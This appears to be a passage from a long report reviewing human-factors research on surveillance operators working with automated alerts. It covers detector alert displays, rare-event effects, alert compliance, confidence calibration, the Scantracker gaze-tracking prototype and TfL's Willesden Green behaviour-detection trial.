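A simple way to show an alert is to draw a box around what the detector has found in each video, but the operator then has to search a large display for boxes. Nguyen, Feng and Liu (2015), in *Hotspot*, tested an alternative that copies every flagged video into a panel in the middle of the screen and leaves the originals in place around it. Each copy stays for two seconds after the alert ends, so that it doesn't flicker when the detector briefly loses someone behind an obstacle.

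The researchers recruited 14 people on a university campus, none of whom had done surveillance work, and asked them to watch 16 videos at once. The videos were animations of people walking around a road junction, seen from above. Participants had to click on any video in which someone dropped a suspicious bag, strayed onto the grass or wore a particular black suit and hat. Each event lasted five seconds. Each participant did the task with Hotspot, with plain boxes and with no detector. The detector was simulated, so the researchers could choose how many events it would miss. The table gives the results with the detector set to be very sensitive.

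| | Busy videos | Quieter videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real events in two minutes | 42 | 18 |
| Real events flagged | 39 | 18 |
| False alerts | 27 | 12 |
| Events found with plain boxes | 52% | 68% |
| Events found with Hotspot | 59% | 86% |

People found more events with either kind of alert than with no detector. Hotspot clearly beat plain boxes only in the quieter videos, and the difference in the busy ones could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues think Hotspot helped in the quieter videos because so many of the alerts were false, but the proportion was about the same in the busy videos (41%, against 40% in the quieter ones). A more likely explanation is that the busy videos produced an alert every two seconds, which is too many to look at and click on however they are arranged on the screen.

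In the quieter videos the detector flagged every real event, yet people using plain boxes missed about a third of them. Someone could have found them all by clicking on every box, but 12 of those clicks would have been wrong.

When the researchers made the detector less sensitive, it flagged an average of 38% of the events. Based on the published averages, participants then found about 36% of the events with plain boxes and 40% with Hotspot. We would expect this if they mostly looked where the detector pointed, although some of the events they found may have been ones it missed. Nguyen and colleagues worry that operators could gradually stop watching the original videos.

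The researchers also excluded two of the 14 participants because about a fifth of their clicks were wrong, which they took as a sign that the two weren't taking the task seriously. They may be right, but real operators might also click on whatever the detector flags.

The experiment is useful evidence about what to do when many alerts arrive together, but much weaker evidence about a quiet night shift, because more than half of the alerts were true and nobody had to watch for longer than two minutes at a time.

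### Alerts for trained and untrained people

Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, used real detection software and a longer task. They recruited 30 students and local residents at Iowa State University and trained half of them in surveillance. Everyone watched a 20-minute video of a crowd and pointed out behaviour that could disturb the crowd. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a detector marking what it had found.

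| Change with the detector | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | +14.5 | +18.3 |
| Mistakes | +8.6 | no clear change |
| Response time | 1.8 seconds faster | 1.1 seconds faster |
| Trust, out of 100 | +16 | no clear change |
| Confidence in own decisions, out of 100 | +22 | no clear change |

The untrained group made about three more mistakes for every five additional correct reports. They also became much more confident. They may have passed on the detector's false alerts while the trained group filtered them out, but this can't be checked because Ameen and colleagues don't report how often the software was wrong.

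Training seems to have mattered more than the detector. Without the detector, trained people made 25.5 more correct reports than untrained people. Using the detector increased the untrained group's total by 14.5. The trained group found the work less demanding with the detector, while the untrained group reported no clear difference.

The comparison between working with and without the detector has a serious flaw. The session with the detector always came second, and participants apparently watched the same video both times, so they may have found more because they remembered it. Memory is a less convincing explanation for the extra mistakes. The comparison between trained and untrained people doesn't have this flaw, because both groups did the sessions in the same order.

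It is also unclear how useful the extra reports would be in a control room, because the researchers took their idea of abnormal behaviour from earlier work that counted sitting, standing and using a wheelchair as abnormal.

### When real events are rare

Real events were common in both experiments, but they are rare in a working control room. Rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of them, as in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's luggage experiment. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

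The prevalence effect resembles the vigilance decrement, but it doesn't depend on fleeting signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the targets in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on.

When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report anything. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that they typically find fewer targets but also make fewer false reports. Some misses result from haste, and people can catch them if they get a chance to correct their last answer.

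Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added mammograms to the ordinary work of a 14-radiologist practice, which raised the share showing cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. None of the radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. They missed more cancers during this routine work than six of them did in a test where cancer was common. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of rounds of a smartphone game about airport security and reports that players were especially bad at finding the very rarest items.

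For an operator who checks only alerts instead of searching all the footage, prevalence is the share of alerts that are true, which is the detector's precision. At the hypothetical site with 100 cameras, where one alert in 3,800 was true, real events would be more than ten times rarer among the alerts than cancers are in breast screening.

Even so, the effect may not carry over in full. An alert shows the operator where to look, and often what to look for, so there is little searching left to cut short. The demand for stronger evidence probably does carry over, and up to a point it is sensible. An operator who wants to minimise the total cost of misses and needless responses should escalate an alert when

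L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M),

where p is precision, F is the cost of a needless response and M is the cost of a miss. L measures the evidence in the clip: how many times likelier such a clip would be if the event were real than if it were not.

Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless response. If one alert in 3,800 is true, the likelihood ratio L has to exceed 38, so the operator should escalate only fairly convincing clips. The threshold drops to 0.09 if one alert in ten is true, and the operator should then escalate almost anything that isn't plainly innocent.

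A rational operator at the first site would therefore dismiss many ambiguous clips of real events. A clip of someone lying on a railway track would still be easy to judge, provided the operator watches it. Thousands of empty clips make the operator less likely to watch, and could also lead them to require too much evidence on a night when trouble is much more likely than usual.

In some experiments, people instead respond to rarity by widening their idea of what counts as a target, so they start reporting things they would earlier have let pass. Cox studies how feedback affects which response occurs. This matters for control rooms because an operator who dismisses an alert may never find out whether that was right.

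It is hard to say which tendency would be stronger in video surveillance. The luggage and mammogram studies used still images, whereas surveillance scenes keep changing, which, as Hodgetts and colleagues note, makes them harder to search. But an operator watching a live scene can wait and see what happens next.

### Dismissing true alerts

Airport baggage screening offers better evidence about how professionals treat unreliable alerts. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) tested 98 working screeners on 384 X-ray images, with up to 15 seconds for each. The screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs hidden inside laptops and other electrical devices.

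One group worked without a detector. For the other two, red frames marked possible explosives. The frames marked 12 of the 16 bombs but also appeared on 34 harmless images, so about 26% of the alerts were true. One of the two groups with a detector saw the devices in trays, and the other saw them inside packed bags, where bombs are harder to recognise.

When the devices were in trays, screeners acted on 58% of the true alerts and 13% of the false ones. Out of 46 alerts, they escalated about seven true ones and four false ones. This raised precision from 26% to about 61%, but they dismissed five of the twelve bombs the detector had found. When the devices were in bags, they acted on 46% of the true alerts and 8% of the false ones.

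Screeners also spotted a few bombs that the detector had missed, but asking them to confirm each alert still made the system worse at catching bombs. The detector flagged three quarters of the bombs, while screeners and detector together caught only about half of those in trays and two in five of those in bags.

Huegli and colleagues attribute this to the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alerts after too many false ones. In *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, Huegli (2021) describes the dependence of compliance on alert reliability as well established. But the 2022 experiment kept the share of true alerts constant and varied how hard the bombs were to see, so it shows most directly that people comply less when they can't confirm an alert with their own eyes. This is a problem for partial automation, because alerts are most valuable for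 events that the operator would not have recognised unaided.

The researchers recommend that airports search every flagged bag further, whatever the screener thinks of the image. This makes sense when a quarter of alerts are true and a search takes a few minutes. But a control room with hundreds of false alerts a day could not send a guard to each one.

Doctors report a similar attitude. The 2026 survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* covered 65 radiologists who used software to detect bleeding in the brain. Only 12 said that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable. About half said they trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it disagreed. If they behave as they say, the software can rarely correct their mistakes, although an alert could still make them look again.

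*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) discusses the possible explanation that people use an alarm system only when they trust it more than they trust themselves. An operator with too much self-confidence would then neglect even a very good detector. Such neglect may be the usual problem, since a systematic review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people rely on AI too little more often than too much.

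Operators' stated trust in a detector may not show whether they use it well. Huegli and colleagues found no significant relation between screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire and their compliance or reliance. By contrast, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people with low trust rejected more good advice from an AI assistant, and people with high trust accepted more bad advice. The difference may be due to the methods, since the screeners answered once, at the end, whereas the assistant's users rated their trust repeatedly as they worked. The strong correlations in *Adjust for Trust* also come from averages over many interactions, which smooth out much of the variation between individual decisions.

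### Trusting the detector's silence

Misses should affect reliance much as false alerts affect compliance. Operators who have seen the detector miss things have a reason to keep looking when it gives no alert. Operators whose detector hardly ever misses lack that reason. According to Huegli and colleagues, this is why people most often overlook what a detector misses when it is very sensitive. Improving sensitivity can therefore make the remaining misses more dangerous.

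In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners missed 60% of the bombs in trays that the detector did not flag, and 82% of those in bags. The researchers conclude that screeners relied too much on the detector. This may be partly right, but the group without a detector also missed around half of the bombs in trays, or more, so many of the unflagged bombs may have been hard to see. The experiment had no unaided group for bombs in bags, so it is impossible to say how many of those misses occurred because the detector did not flag the bomb.

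Most of the research that Müller (2025) reviews in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* found that false alerts damaged trust and performance more than misses did. But most of the experiments used difficult tasks, in which people may not notice the misses. One study found that the two kinds of error damaged trust about equally when both were easy to spot.

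Müller cites evidence that people underestimate a detector's reliability if it fails on images that seem easy to them. An operator who has seen the software classify a wall as luggage may well start to doubt its correct alerts too.

In Müller's own experiments, participants saw scenes of people near railway tracks, with coloured marks over those a simulated detector had found, and rated how well it had done. Their ratings depended most on where people stood in relation to the tracks, even though the instructions had explained that the detector could not take this into account. Similarly, an operator might lose faith in a detector when it misses somebody in danger but not when it misses somebody on an otherwise empty platform, although the software has made the same error both times.

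### Looking only where the alert points

A false alert can do harm even if the operator correctly rejects it. CASRA (2025), a Swiss security research centre, describes an experiment in which 112 trained screeners checked X-ray images with the help of an explosives detector. They were less likely to find a knife when the detector had raised a false alert about a different part of the image. Similarly, a control room operator who zooms in on a harmless suitcase after a false alert might miss a theft at the other end of the platform.

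A possible mechanism, discussed in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, is that a cue makes people end their search too soon. CASRA recommends telling screeners to inspect the whole image after every alert. The equivalent in video, looking around the scene and perhaps at neighbouring cameras before closing the alert, would take longer.

Another remedy is to delay the cue. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared marks shown with a mammogram to marks shown only after people had searched it themselves. The delayed marks led to fewer misses overall without increasing false reports. When people could choose whether to see the marks, they seldom asked for them.

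An operator can't search thousands of hours of video before each alert, but the system could play the flagged clip first without a box and then with it. That would give the operator a chance to notice something else in the scene. It would also take longer, so it probably suits sites with few alerts. Someone would also have to test whether the mammogram result holds for video.

What operators hear about the detector could also affect their decisions. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* presents evidence that people find more cancers if they know the software can be wrong. A similar reminder would be easy to try in video surveillance, although operators who receive hundreds of false alerts a day hardly need it. It would be more useful at a site where alerts are few and usually right.

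### Showing how sure the detector is

A displayed confidence score could help operators decide which alerts deserve the most attention. Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, tested this with a simulated system that helped people detect and track events on video. They varied the information about the system's confidence and measured how demanding people found the work. They also gave participants a secondary task, since people who do better on it presumably have more attention to spare.

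When the system displayed reliable information about its confidence, workload fell significantly and spare mental capacity rose. *Automatic Components of Integrated CCTV Surveillance Systems* (2009), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found no evidence that greater system accuracy changed workload. A more accurate detector may save little effort if the operator still has to examine every alert with equal care. A good confidence score lets the operator examine some alerts more briefly.

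The researchers measured workload, reliance and performance on the secondary task, so the experiments don't show that operators with a confidence score catch more real events. A lower workload would help them catch more only if they used the spare capacity to watch other scenes.

More detailed alerts aren't always better. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a 2026 study of subway baggage checks, tested people working with a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The detector showed either "danger" or "safe", or used a four-grade scale that added "warning" and "possible-safe". With the two-grade version, people told dangerous bags from safe ones better as the detector became more accurate. With the four-grade version, they improved between 70% and 80% but did worse at 90%.

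The researchers suggest that graded advice helps people correct a mediocre detector but adds unnecessary decisions when the detector is very good. This is plausible, but the study had only six usable participants at each level of accuracy, so one or two unusual people could have produced the decline. Targets were also present in 30% of the images. When real events are rare, even a detector that is right 90% of the time sends mostly false alerts, and operators would still need a way to rank them.

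### When a confidence score can be believed

A confidence score has to be calibrated, which means that the number matches how often the alerts are true. Among alerts marked 80%, about 80% should be real events, and among alerts marked 10%, about 10% should be. In symbols,

P(real event | displayed score = c) = c

for every score c that the system displays. Without this, a score can do harm, because *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which high displayed confidence increased people's trust in the software.

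Raw detector scores usually don't meet this condition, and Yao and colleagues pointed out that theirs didn't. Developers can use footage whose contents they know to convert raw scores into probabilities, but the conversion is valid only if real events are as common at the site as in that footage.

Suppose developers calibrate a detector on clips, half of which show a fight. A score of 80% then means odds of four to one that a clip shows a fight. If a control room installs the detector at a site where only one clip in a hundred shows a fight, the odds before the detector analyzes a clip are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The correct odds for the same score are 4 × 1/99, or about 0.04. Only about 4% of alerts marked 80% would be true, and operators would soon learn to ignore the score.

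A confidence score can also be right on average but wrong under particular conditions. For example, a detector might mark 150 alerts as 80% certain, 100 by day and 50 at night. If 95 of the daytime alerts and 25 of the night-time alerts are true, the score is right overall, because 120 of 150 is 80%. But 95% of the daytime alerts are true and only 50% of the night-time ones, so the operator should trust a daytime alert more than its score and a night-time alert much less. The developers would have to check calibration separately for different cameras and conditions.

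Even a perfectly calibrated score may be useless for deciding which alerts to check first. If ten alerts in every hundred are true, a system that gives every alert a 10% chance of being true is calibrated, but it ranks them all equally. A better system, just as well calibrated, might give ten alerts an 80% chance, of which eight are true, and the other ninety a 2% chance, of which two are true. The operator can then find most of the real events by checking the ten high-scoring clips first.

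The operator also needs information that the detector lacks. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Steyvers and others showing that the benefit of combining human and machine judgments depends both on calibration and on how much their strengths and weaknesses overlap. If the operator and the detector both perform poorly in darkness and crowds, a calibrated score of 50% correctly marks an alert as doubtful but doesn't help the operator decide whether it is real.

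Calibration is hard to check at a single site because real events are rare. With 25 alerts marked 80%, the share that turn out to be true could easily lie between 64% and 96% by chance. With 400, the range narrows to 76% to 84%, but about 320 of the alerts would have to be real events. The hypothetical site has 91 real events a year, so collecting 320 would take three and a half years even if every one received a score of 80%. Developers could pool results from many sites or stage events, but sites differ, and Yao and colleagues' detector recognised staged thefts much better than real ones.

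If control rooms use operators' verdicts as the record of which alerts were true, they can record real threats as false alerts. In the baggage experiment, this would have happened to five of the twelve correctly flagged bombs, and a detector recalibrated on those verdicts would have given lower confidence scores to the bombs that screeners failed to recognise. To avoid this, somebody who doesn't know the first operator's decision would have to review a sample of the dismissed alerts, ideally with evidence from outside the video, such as police reports or stock records.

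## Scantracker, a tool that monitors the operator's attention

Scantracker, a prototype from researchers at Université Laval in Quebec and the technology company Thales, tracks the operator's eyes and shows a notification when the operator has neglected a camera, has stared at one for too long or seems to be losing alertness. It does not analyse the footage, so the operator still has to detect events.

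### Highlighting what people neglect

*EyeFrame* (Taylor, Bilgrien and colleagues, 2015) tested a similar idea with a computer game in which 42 players supervised firefighting robots on four to ten maps at once. The robots wandered on their own but rescued people and puppies sooner if a player sent them to the right spot. For one group, an eye tracker identified the map the player had gone longest without looking at, and a red frame appeared around it. A second group saw frames that moved at random, and a third saw none.

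With seven or more maps, the players with helpful frames rescued clearly more victims than the others. They also reacted faster and spread their attention more evenly, while the other groups favoured the middle of the screen. Random frames made players slower than no frames at all. The researchers also report that the helpful frames reduced mental effort, measured by pupil size, but only compared with the random frames.

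The game suited this kind of cue because victims waited until a robot reached them. The longer a player ignored a map, the more likely it was that someone there needed help. Events on surveillance cameras often end by themselves. If events of one kind start at random on a camera, at a low rate λ, and each lasts for a time D, then the chance that the operator would find a new one by looking now is about

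λ × min(t, D),

where t is the time since the operator last looked and min(t, D) is the smaller of the two times.

The time since the operator last looked at a camera is a good guide to where lasting events may be found, but it is almost no help in finding brief ones. If a suitcase stays on a platform for twenty minutes, a camera that the operator has ignored for ten minutes is ten times as likely to show a new suitcase as one ignored for a minute. The two cameras are equally likely to show a robbery that lasts ten seconds.

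### The three notifications

*Gaze-aware support for security surveillance* (Marois, Lafond and Tremblay, 2026) describes the version of Scantracker that the researchers brought into a working control room. The operator wears a Microsoft HoloLens 2, a headset with a see-through visor that can display graphics over the real room. The headset records the direction of the operator's gaze 30 times a second. The researchers first entered the position of every camera picture and desk monitor so that the software could match each gaze point to what the operator was looking at.

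| Notification | Trigger | What the operator sees | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected camera | No look at the camera for ten minutes | Flashing yellow chevrons around the picture, or at the top right of the view if the picture is out of sight | 2 minutes |
| Tunnelling | 80% of gaze points on one camera over two minutes | An orange bar that moves around the picture for three seconds | 28 seconds |
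| Falling vigilance | Eye movements well below the operator's own baseline | A clipboard and a cup of coffee at the lower right | 20 seconds |

Scantracker counts a camera as viewed if, within one second, the headset records at least 20 gaze points and 80% of them fall on that camera. A glance of about a second therefore resets the ten-minute timer. The chevrons disappear when the operator looks at the camera, or after 40 seconds.

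With a two-minute gap between notifications, the tool would take at least two hours to direct an operator to every camera on a wall of 60. CPNI expects an operator to check that many in five minutes. The tool can remind an operator about a few forgotten cameras, but it can't replace a routine of checking them all.

The second notification addresses attentional tunnelling. *A Study on Improving Attention Redirection in Complex Systems* (Peillard, Cunin et al., 2024) describes this as focusing too much on one task or source of information and neglecting others. If the headset records every gaze point, 80% of the points in two minutes represent 96 seconds of looking. An operator who is following a fight may well look at one camera for that long, and the software can't distinguish this from idle staring.

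The vigilance notification depends on how often the eyes come to rest, how long they stay there and how fast they move. It appears if any of these falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below a baseline from the first ten minutes of the session. The operator is then supposed to close both eyes for ten seconds, with a sound as a cue. When the operator is looking at the desk monitors, the software waits another 20 seconds, because someone reading an email also moves their eyes slowly.

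This notification can also be a false alert. If the measurements follow a bell curve, each of the three will be that low about 7% of the time even in someone whose alertness never changes. If they vary independently, at least one will be that low about 19% of the time. The baseline can also hide real fatigue, because an operator who is already tired at the start of a session will be compared with measurements taken while they were tired.

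### Better scanning without better detection

*Gaze-aware cognitive assistant for multiscreen surveillance* (Tremblay, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of an early version, without the vigilance notification added later. Participants watched a simulated city event for incidents such as a fire or a fight, using eight cameras, of which they could display six at a time. According to Marois and colleagues, people with Scantracker spent less time on visual search than a control group but did not detect more incidents.

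One possible reason is that six pictures are too few for anyone to need much help. In the EyeFrame game, the clear benefit began at seven maps. Another possible reason is inattentional blindness. An eye tracker would have shown Näsholm and colleagues' participants looking at the right screen even when they missed the woman in the background.

In two later simulations by the same research group, in 2020 and 2024, Scantracker also improved how people scanned the screens. These results are encouraging signs that people respond to the notifications, but better scanning is only valuable if it helps operators catch more incidents.

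Tremblay and colleagues called their results preliminary and did not settle how often warnings should appear or what form they should take. A warning that is easy to notice also adds to the operator's workload.

### Quebec City Airport

In the study published in April 2026, Marois and colleagues tested Scantracker in the operations control centre of Quebec City Airport, where a video wall shows feeds from 60 cameras. The operators also answer calls, write security reports and coordinate staff on the ground. Ten operators volunteered, with an average of just over two years' experience. Six worked as usual and four used Scantracker. They were assigned to the groups by work shift rather than at random.

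The operators completed 25 sessions of about an hour each, 13 of them with the tool. Two operators completed nine of those 13, so their opinions weigh heavily in the averages.

After each session, operators rated their workload on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.7 with Scantracker and 2.1 without it, both far below the averages of just over 5 in the earlier simulations. Almost all of the difference between the groups came from the question about how well they thought they had performed. Operators without the tool gave themselves 9.4 out of 10, and operators with it gave themselves 6.2. The two groups rated mental demand nearly the same.

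The researchers suggest that the notifications made operators more aware of the cameras they were neglecting. If so, the lower score is a good sign, because an operator who believes they have missed nothing has little reason to look again. But the tool may also have distracted them, or the four may have been more modest than the six. With so few people, the statistical analysis could not establish that the difference was real.

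Operators also rated how useful each notification was, out of 10:

| Notification | Earlier laboratory study | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected camera | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Falling vigilance | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Tunnelling | 5.5 | 2.3 |

Marois and colleagues think experienced operators may depend less on the tool during routine work, and that it could be more useful for beginners or in busy periods. The many incidents in simulations may also matter, because on an ordinary shift an operator who follows the chevrons will nearly always find nothing happening.

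The ratings may even be too favourable, because operators chose when and for how long to use the tool, and those who disliked it could stop taking part.

The headset caused no nausea and few headaches, but operators rated its comfort only 2.9 out of 5. One found it heavy, and another could not read a telephone display through the tinted visor. Sometimes the headset failed to recognise the room, so the operator had to restart it.

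Operators could switch off any notification from a menu that appeared next to their hand when they looked down at the keyboard. The study describes only one operator doing so, who accidentally turned off the neglected-camera notifications once or twice while typing. The usefulness ratings are therefore a better guide to which notification operators would willingly give up, and they suggest it would be the tunnelling notification.

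### Why the airport study could not measure detection

Security concerns prevented the researchers from intervening during real surveillance, so they could not stage incidents for operators to find. Real incidents were also too rare to rely on. Marois and colleagues cite an estimate that an operator at a local police station might encounter one critical incident every four days. The 25 sessions lasted about 26 hours in total, so at that rate they would probably include no incidents.

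A longer study would have the same problem. Suppose Scantracker raised detection from 55%, the rate among Donald's operators, to 65%. To have an 80% chance of confirming this with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 370 incidents with the tool and 370 without it. With one incident every four days, the study would take eight years. Someone would also have to search the recordings for incidents the operators missed. Staged incidents are the only practical way to measure detection, and the airport would have to agree to them.

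The study also does not show whether operators' scanning changed, because the control group wore no eye tracker. A later study could have the control group wear the same headset with its notifications turned off. This would also separate the effect of the notifications from the effect of wearing a heavy, tinted headset.

### What each kind of alert can correct

Scantracker can help when an operator misses an event because they did not look at the camera. It works for any kind of event, including one that no programmer anticipated. For example, if a ceiling starts to leak in a quiet corridor and the site's detector only recognises abandoned bags, a notification that the operator has neglected that corridor's camera may still lead them to see the leak.

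Scantracker can help only if the event lasts long enough, though. A scene detector can send an alert during a ten-second robbery if it recognises the robbery.

A scene detector can also help an operator who is looking at the right picture but has not noticed the event, because it can mark where the event is. Scantracker would treat that camera as checked. The vigilance notification might help a drowsy operator, but not one who is paying attention to something else in the scene.

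Neither tool does much to help an operator who sees a theft but mistakes it for a joke between friends. According to Université Laval's *Cognition and Security Surveillance*, operators can still miss an event that a detector has flagged.

An eye tracker might reduce that last kind of error. If it showed that the operator had dismissed an alert without looking at the flagged part of the picture, the system could replay the clip. *Attention allocation aid for visual search* (2017) describes a more ambitious tool that uses eye movements to estimate how thoroughly someone has searched an image, then recommends continuing or moving on. It helped in an experiment modelled on surveillance missions. Such a tool could help operators avoid ending a search too soon, but surveillance video keeps changing, so even a thorough search can be out of date a minute later.

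Scantracker also has an ethical advantage over a scene detector, because its notifications do not mark anyone in the footage as suspicious. It could make operators divide their attention more fairly between places, but they could still spend their time at each place watching teenagers.

### The cost of interruptions

At the airport, one operator complained that notifications about other cameras arrived while they were trying to watch particular ones. Marois and colleagues suggest showing these notifications only when the operator is busy with another task. But that timing could also be disruptive. Another operator found it harder to concentrate on clerical work because they were "constantly waiting for other notifications".

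A third operator, however, received many notifications while working at the computer and found them useful as a reminder to look up.

Scantracker may work better if it interrupts operators less often and for better reasons. It applied the same ten-minute limit to all 60 cameras, though a crowded security checkpoint presumably needs more attention than a locked storeroom. The researchers propose giving important cameras their own notification schedules. A site could also set each camera's limit based on how long the relevant events usually last.

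### Recording where operators look

The headset collects up to 108,000 gaze points an hour from each operator. The people at the airport volunteered for a study that a university ethics committee had approved, but an employee whose manager requires the headset would be in a very different position.

If a passenger is assaulted and the gaze record shows that the operator had not looked at the relevant camera for fourteen minutes, an employer could use the record to discipline the operator, even if they had spent that time on reports the employer had asked for. The same record could protect an operator who was looking at the right camera but missed something most people would have missed. It could also expose someone like Macnish's John, who uses the cameras to follow an ex-girlfriend, if he keeps returning to those along her route.

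Marois and colleagues hope that tools of this kind will keep operators engaged and accountable, but these aims can conflict. If managers judged operators by how many cameras they neglected, operators could most easily get a good score by looking at each picture in turn for one second. The record would then show excellent coverage, even though the operators had taken in very little.

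## The behaviour-detection trial at Willesden Green station

From October 2022 to the end of September 2023, Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, tested a behaviour detector at Willesden Green station. Its alerts went to station supervisors, who had plenty of other work and were free to ignore them. The fullest account is TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, an internal report on this "proof of concept" (PoC), which TfL released with parts blacked out under freedom of information law.

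### What the detector looked for

TfL wanted to run the trial at a busy station with few staff. Before the pandemic, passengers entered or left Willesden Green about 25,000 times a day. Virgin Media O2 supplied software that analysed images from 24 of the station's cameras, which were about 20 years old.

TfL listed 77 possible uses and chose 11 with help from station staff. Some required the detector to recognise an object, such as a wheelchair, a weapon, an unattended bag or litter. For others it applied a rule about where someone was and for how long. It sent an alert if a person stood over the yellow line at the platform edge for more than 30 seconds, sat on a bench for more than 10 minutes or loitered in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes. TfL based some of these limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on its network. The detector also looked for people on the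 track or on the floor, and for several kinds of fare evasion, including jumping over a gate and "tailgating" (following a paying passenger through).

Before TfL launched each trigger, people acted out the event at the station to train the software. For the weapons trigger, a police firearms officer posed around the closed station with a machete and a handgun.

### What supervisors saw and did

Alerts appeared on an iPad that TfL had fixed beside the only desktop screen in the supervisors' office, because the supervisors needed the desktop screen for other applications. A supervisor could open an alert and look at still images, in which the software had blurred people's faces. Some triggers produced three images taken a second apart.

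The supervisor then pressed one of three buttons. "Invalid" meant the detector had made a mistake. "Valid (Action Required)" meant the detector was right and the supervisor needed to act, such as by making an announcement or sending a colleague. "Valid (No Action Required)" meant the detector was right but no action was needed.

TfL agreed with the trade unions that using the system would be voluntary. It also promised not to use it to discipline staff or measure their performance, which avoids the conflict that recording operators' eye movements could create. Twenty-five supervisors and managers tried the system. Some used it on every shift, some rarely worked at the station and forgot their login details, and a small group didn't want to use it. Supervisors responded to fewer alerts towards the end of the trial.

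### Fifty alerts a day

The system generated over 44,000 alerts in the year, or about 120 a day. It sent over 19,000 of them to supervisors and kept the other 25,000 only for later analysis. Supervisors therefore received about 52 alerts a day, or one every 28 minutes around the clock. TfL gives a daily average of 55, perhaps because it left out days when the system was offline.

| What the detector looked for | Alerts | Sent to supervisors |
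|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 | No |
| People passing platform-end gates or entering closed platforms | just over 7,000 | Yes |
| Prams | 4,276 | No |
| Standing over the yellow line | 2,194 | Yes |
| Sitting on a bench for over ten minutes | 1,953 | Yes |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 | Yes |
| Loitering in a safeguarding area | 433 | Yes |
| Excessive luggage | 226 | No |
| Passengers stuck at the gates or stairs | 127 | Yes |
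| Unattended items | 76 | Yes |
| Raised arms | 66 | Yes |
| Wheelchairs | 59 | Yes |
| Leaning over the platform edge | 39 | Yes |
| Weapons | 6 | Yes |

The counts include simulations, which presumably produced all six weapons alerts, since TfL reports no real weapons incidents. The totals are also slightly inconsistent, because fare evasion alone accounts for more than the 25,000 alerts that supposedly never went to supervisors. TfL gives no count for litter, people on the floor or people on the track, though these probably make up most of the roughly 6,000 live alerts missing from the table.

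Supervisors acknowledged just over 60% of the alerts they received, which left about 20 a day without a response. They acknowledged only 36% of alerts from the safeguarding triggers, which included the yellow line and the benches. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late. TfL then had the system acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour, which would have improved the recorded average response time without getting anyone to respond faster.

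### How accurate was it?

The only overall measure of accuracy that TfL gives is that supervisors marked 1% of alerts as invalid. The other 99% were not necessarily useful. For example, an alert about a train driver walking through a staff gate counted as valid because the detector had correctly found a person there.

Even as a measure of the detector's mistakes, 1%, or about 190 of the alerts sent to supervisors, is probably too low. The bike and e-scooter triggers alone sent 644 alerts, and TfL switched them off because the software couldn't distinguish e-scooters from children's scooters, or permitted bikes from prohibited ones. If just a third of those alerts were mistaken, that would exceed 190. A likely explanation is that supervisors didn't bother to mark many of the bad alerts.

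TfL could have published a better measure, the share of alerts that supervisors marked as needing action. The closest available figure is that over 300 alerts led to an extra announcement asking passengers to stand behind the yellow line. If these all came from the yellow-line trigger, about one in seven of its alerts led to an announcement. The trigger went off about six times a day, so the station could have played the message automatically without annoying passengers much.

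There is no figure for sensitivity either. Staff watched several hours of recordings to find fare evasion that the detector had missed. Retraining it on these cases produced a "huge increase" in alerts, so the earlier version must have missed a lot. Direct sunlight and shadows over the benches also caused errors.

The system sometimes failed altogether. In the early stages, a graphics processor stopped working and some alerts didn't appear, and the system went offline for several days because its router had used up its data allowance. Operators who take the absence of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong need to know that the system is running. TfL later added reports that showed when cameras were offline or sending too few frames.

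### Raised arms instead of aggression

TfL originally wanted the detector to recognise aggression towards staff, but there wasn't enough training data. It used raised arms as a proxy instead, since they are easier to detect and sometimes accompany aggression.

In *Test tube*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House, O'Malley explains that people often raise their arms in violent situations, for example to surrender. People also raise their arms for other reasons, and O'Malley reports that this sometimes caused false alerts. Alerts based on raised arms would presumably also miss someone who threatened a member of staff with both hands in their pockets.

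TfL recorded no violence against staff at the station during the trial, so each of the 66 alerts for raised arms was either a response to a simulation or a false alert for such violence. The trial therefore could not show whether using raised arms as a proxy would detect a real attack.

However, TfL found another use for the gesture. An employee who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to call for help. This is a much better use of the detector because the employee deliberately makes a movement they know it recognises, so it doesn't have to infer aggression from a movement that may mean something else. But the alarm only works if a supervisor sees the alert, and supervisors left more than a third of their alerts unacknowledged. Relying on it would be dangerous for staff without a louder signal or a second person to receive the alert.

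Sitting on a bench for ten minutes is also a proxy, in this case for suicide risk. Nearly everyone who does it is presumably fine, but the proxy may still be reasonable if staff respond by glancing at the camera feed or asking whether the person is all right.

### Alerts for someone with a station to run

A control room operator's main job is to watch for events, so handling a correct alert about a minor event is at least part of that job. For a station supervisor, the same alert interrupts other work, which is worthwhile only if the supervisor should stop and act on it.

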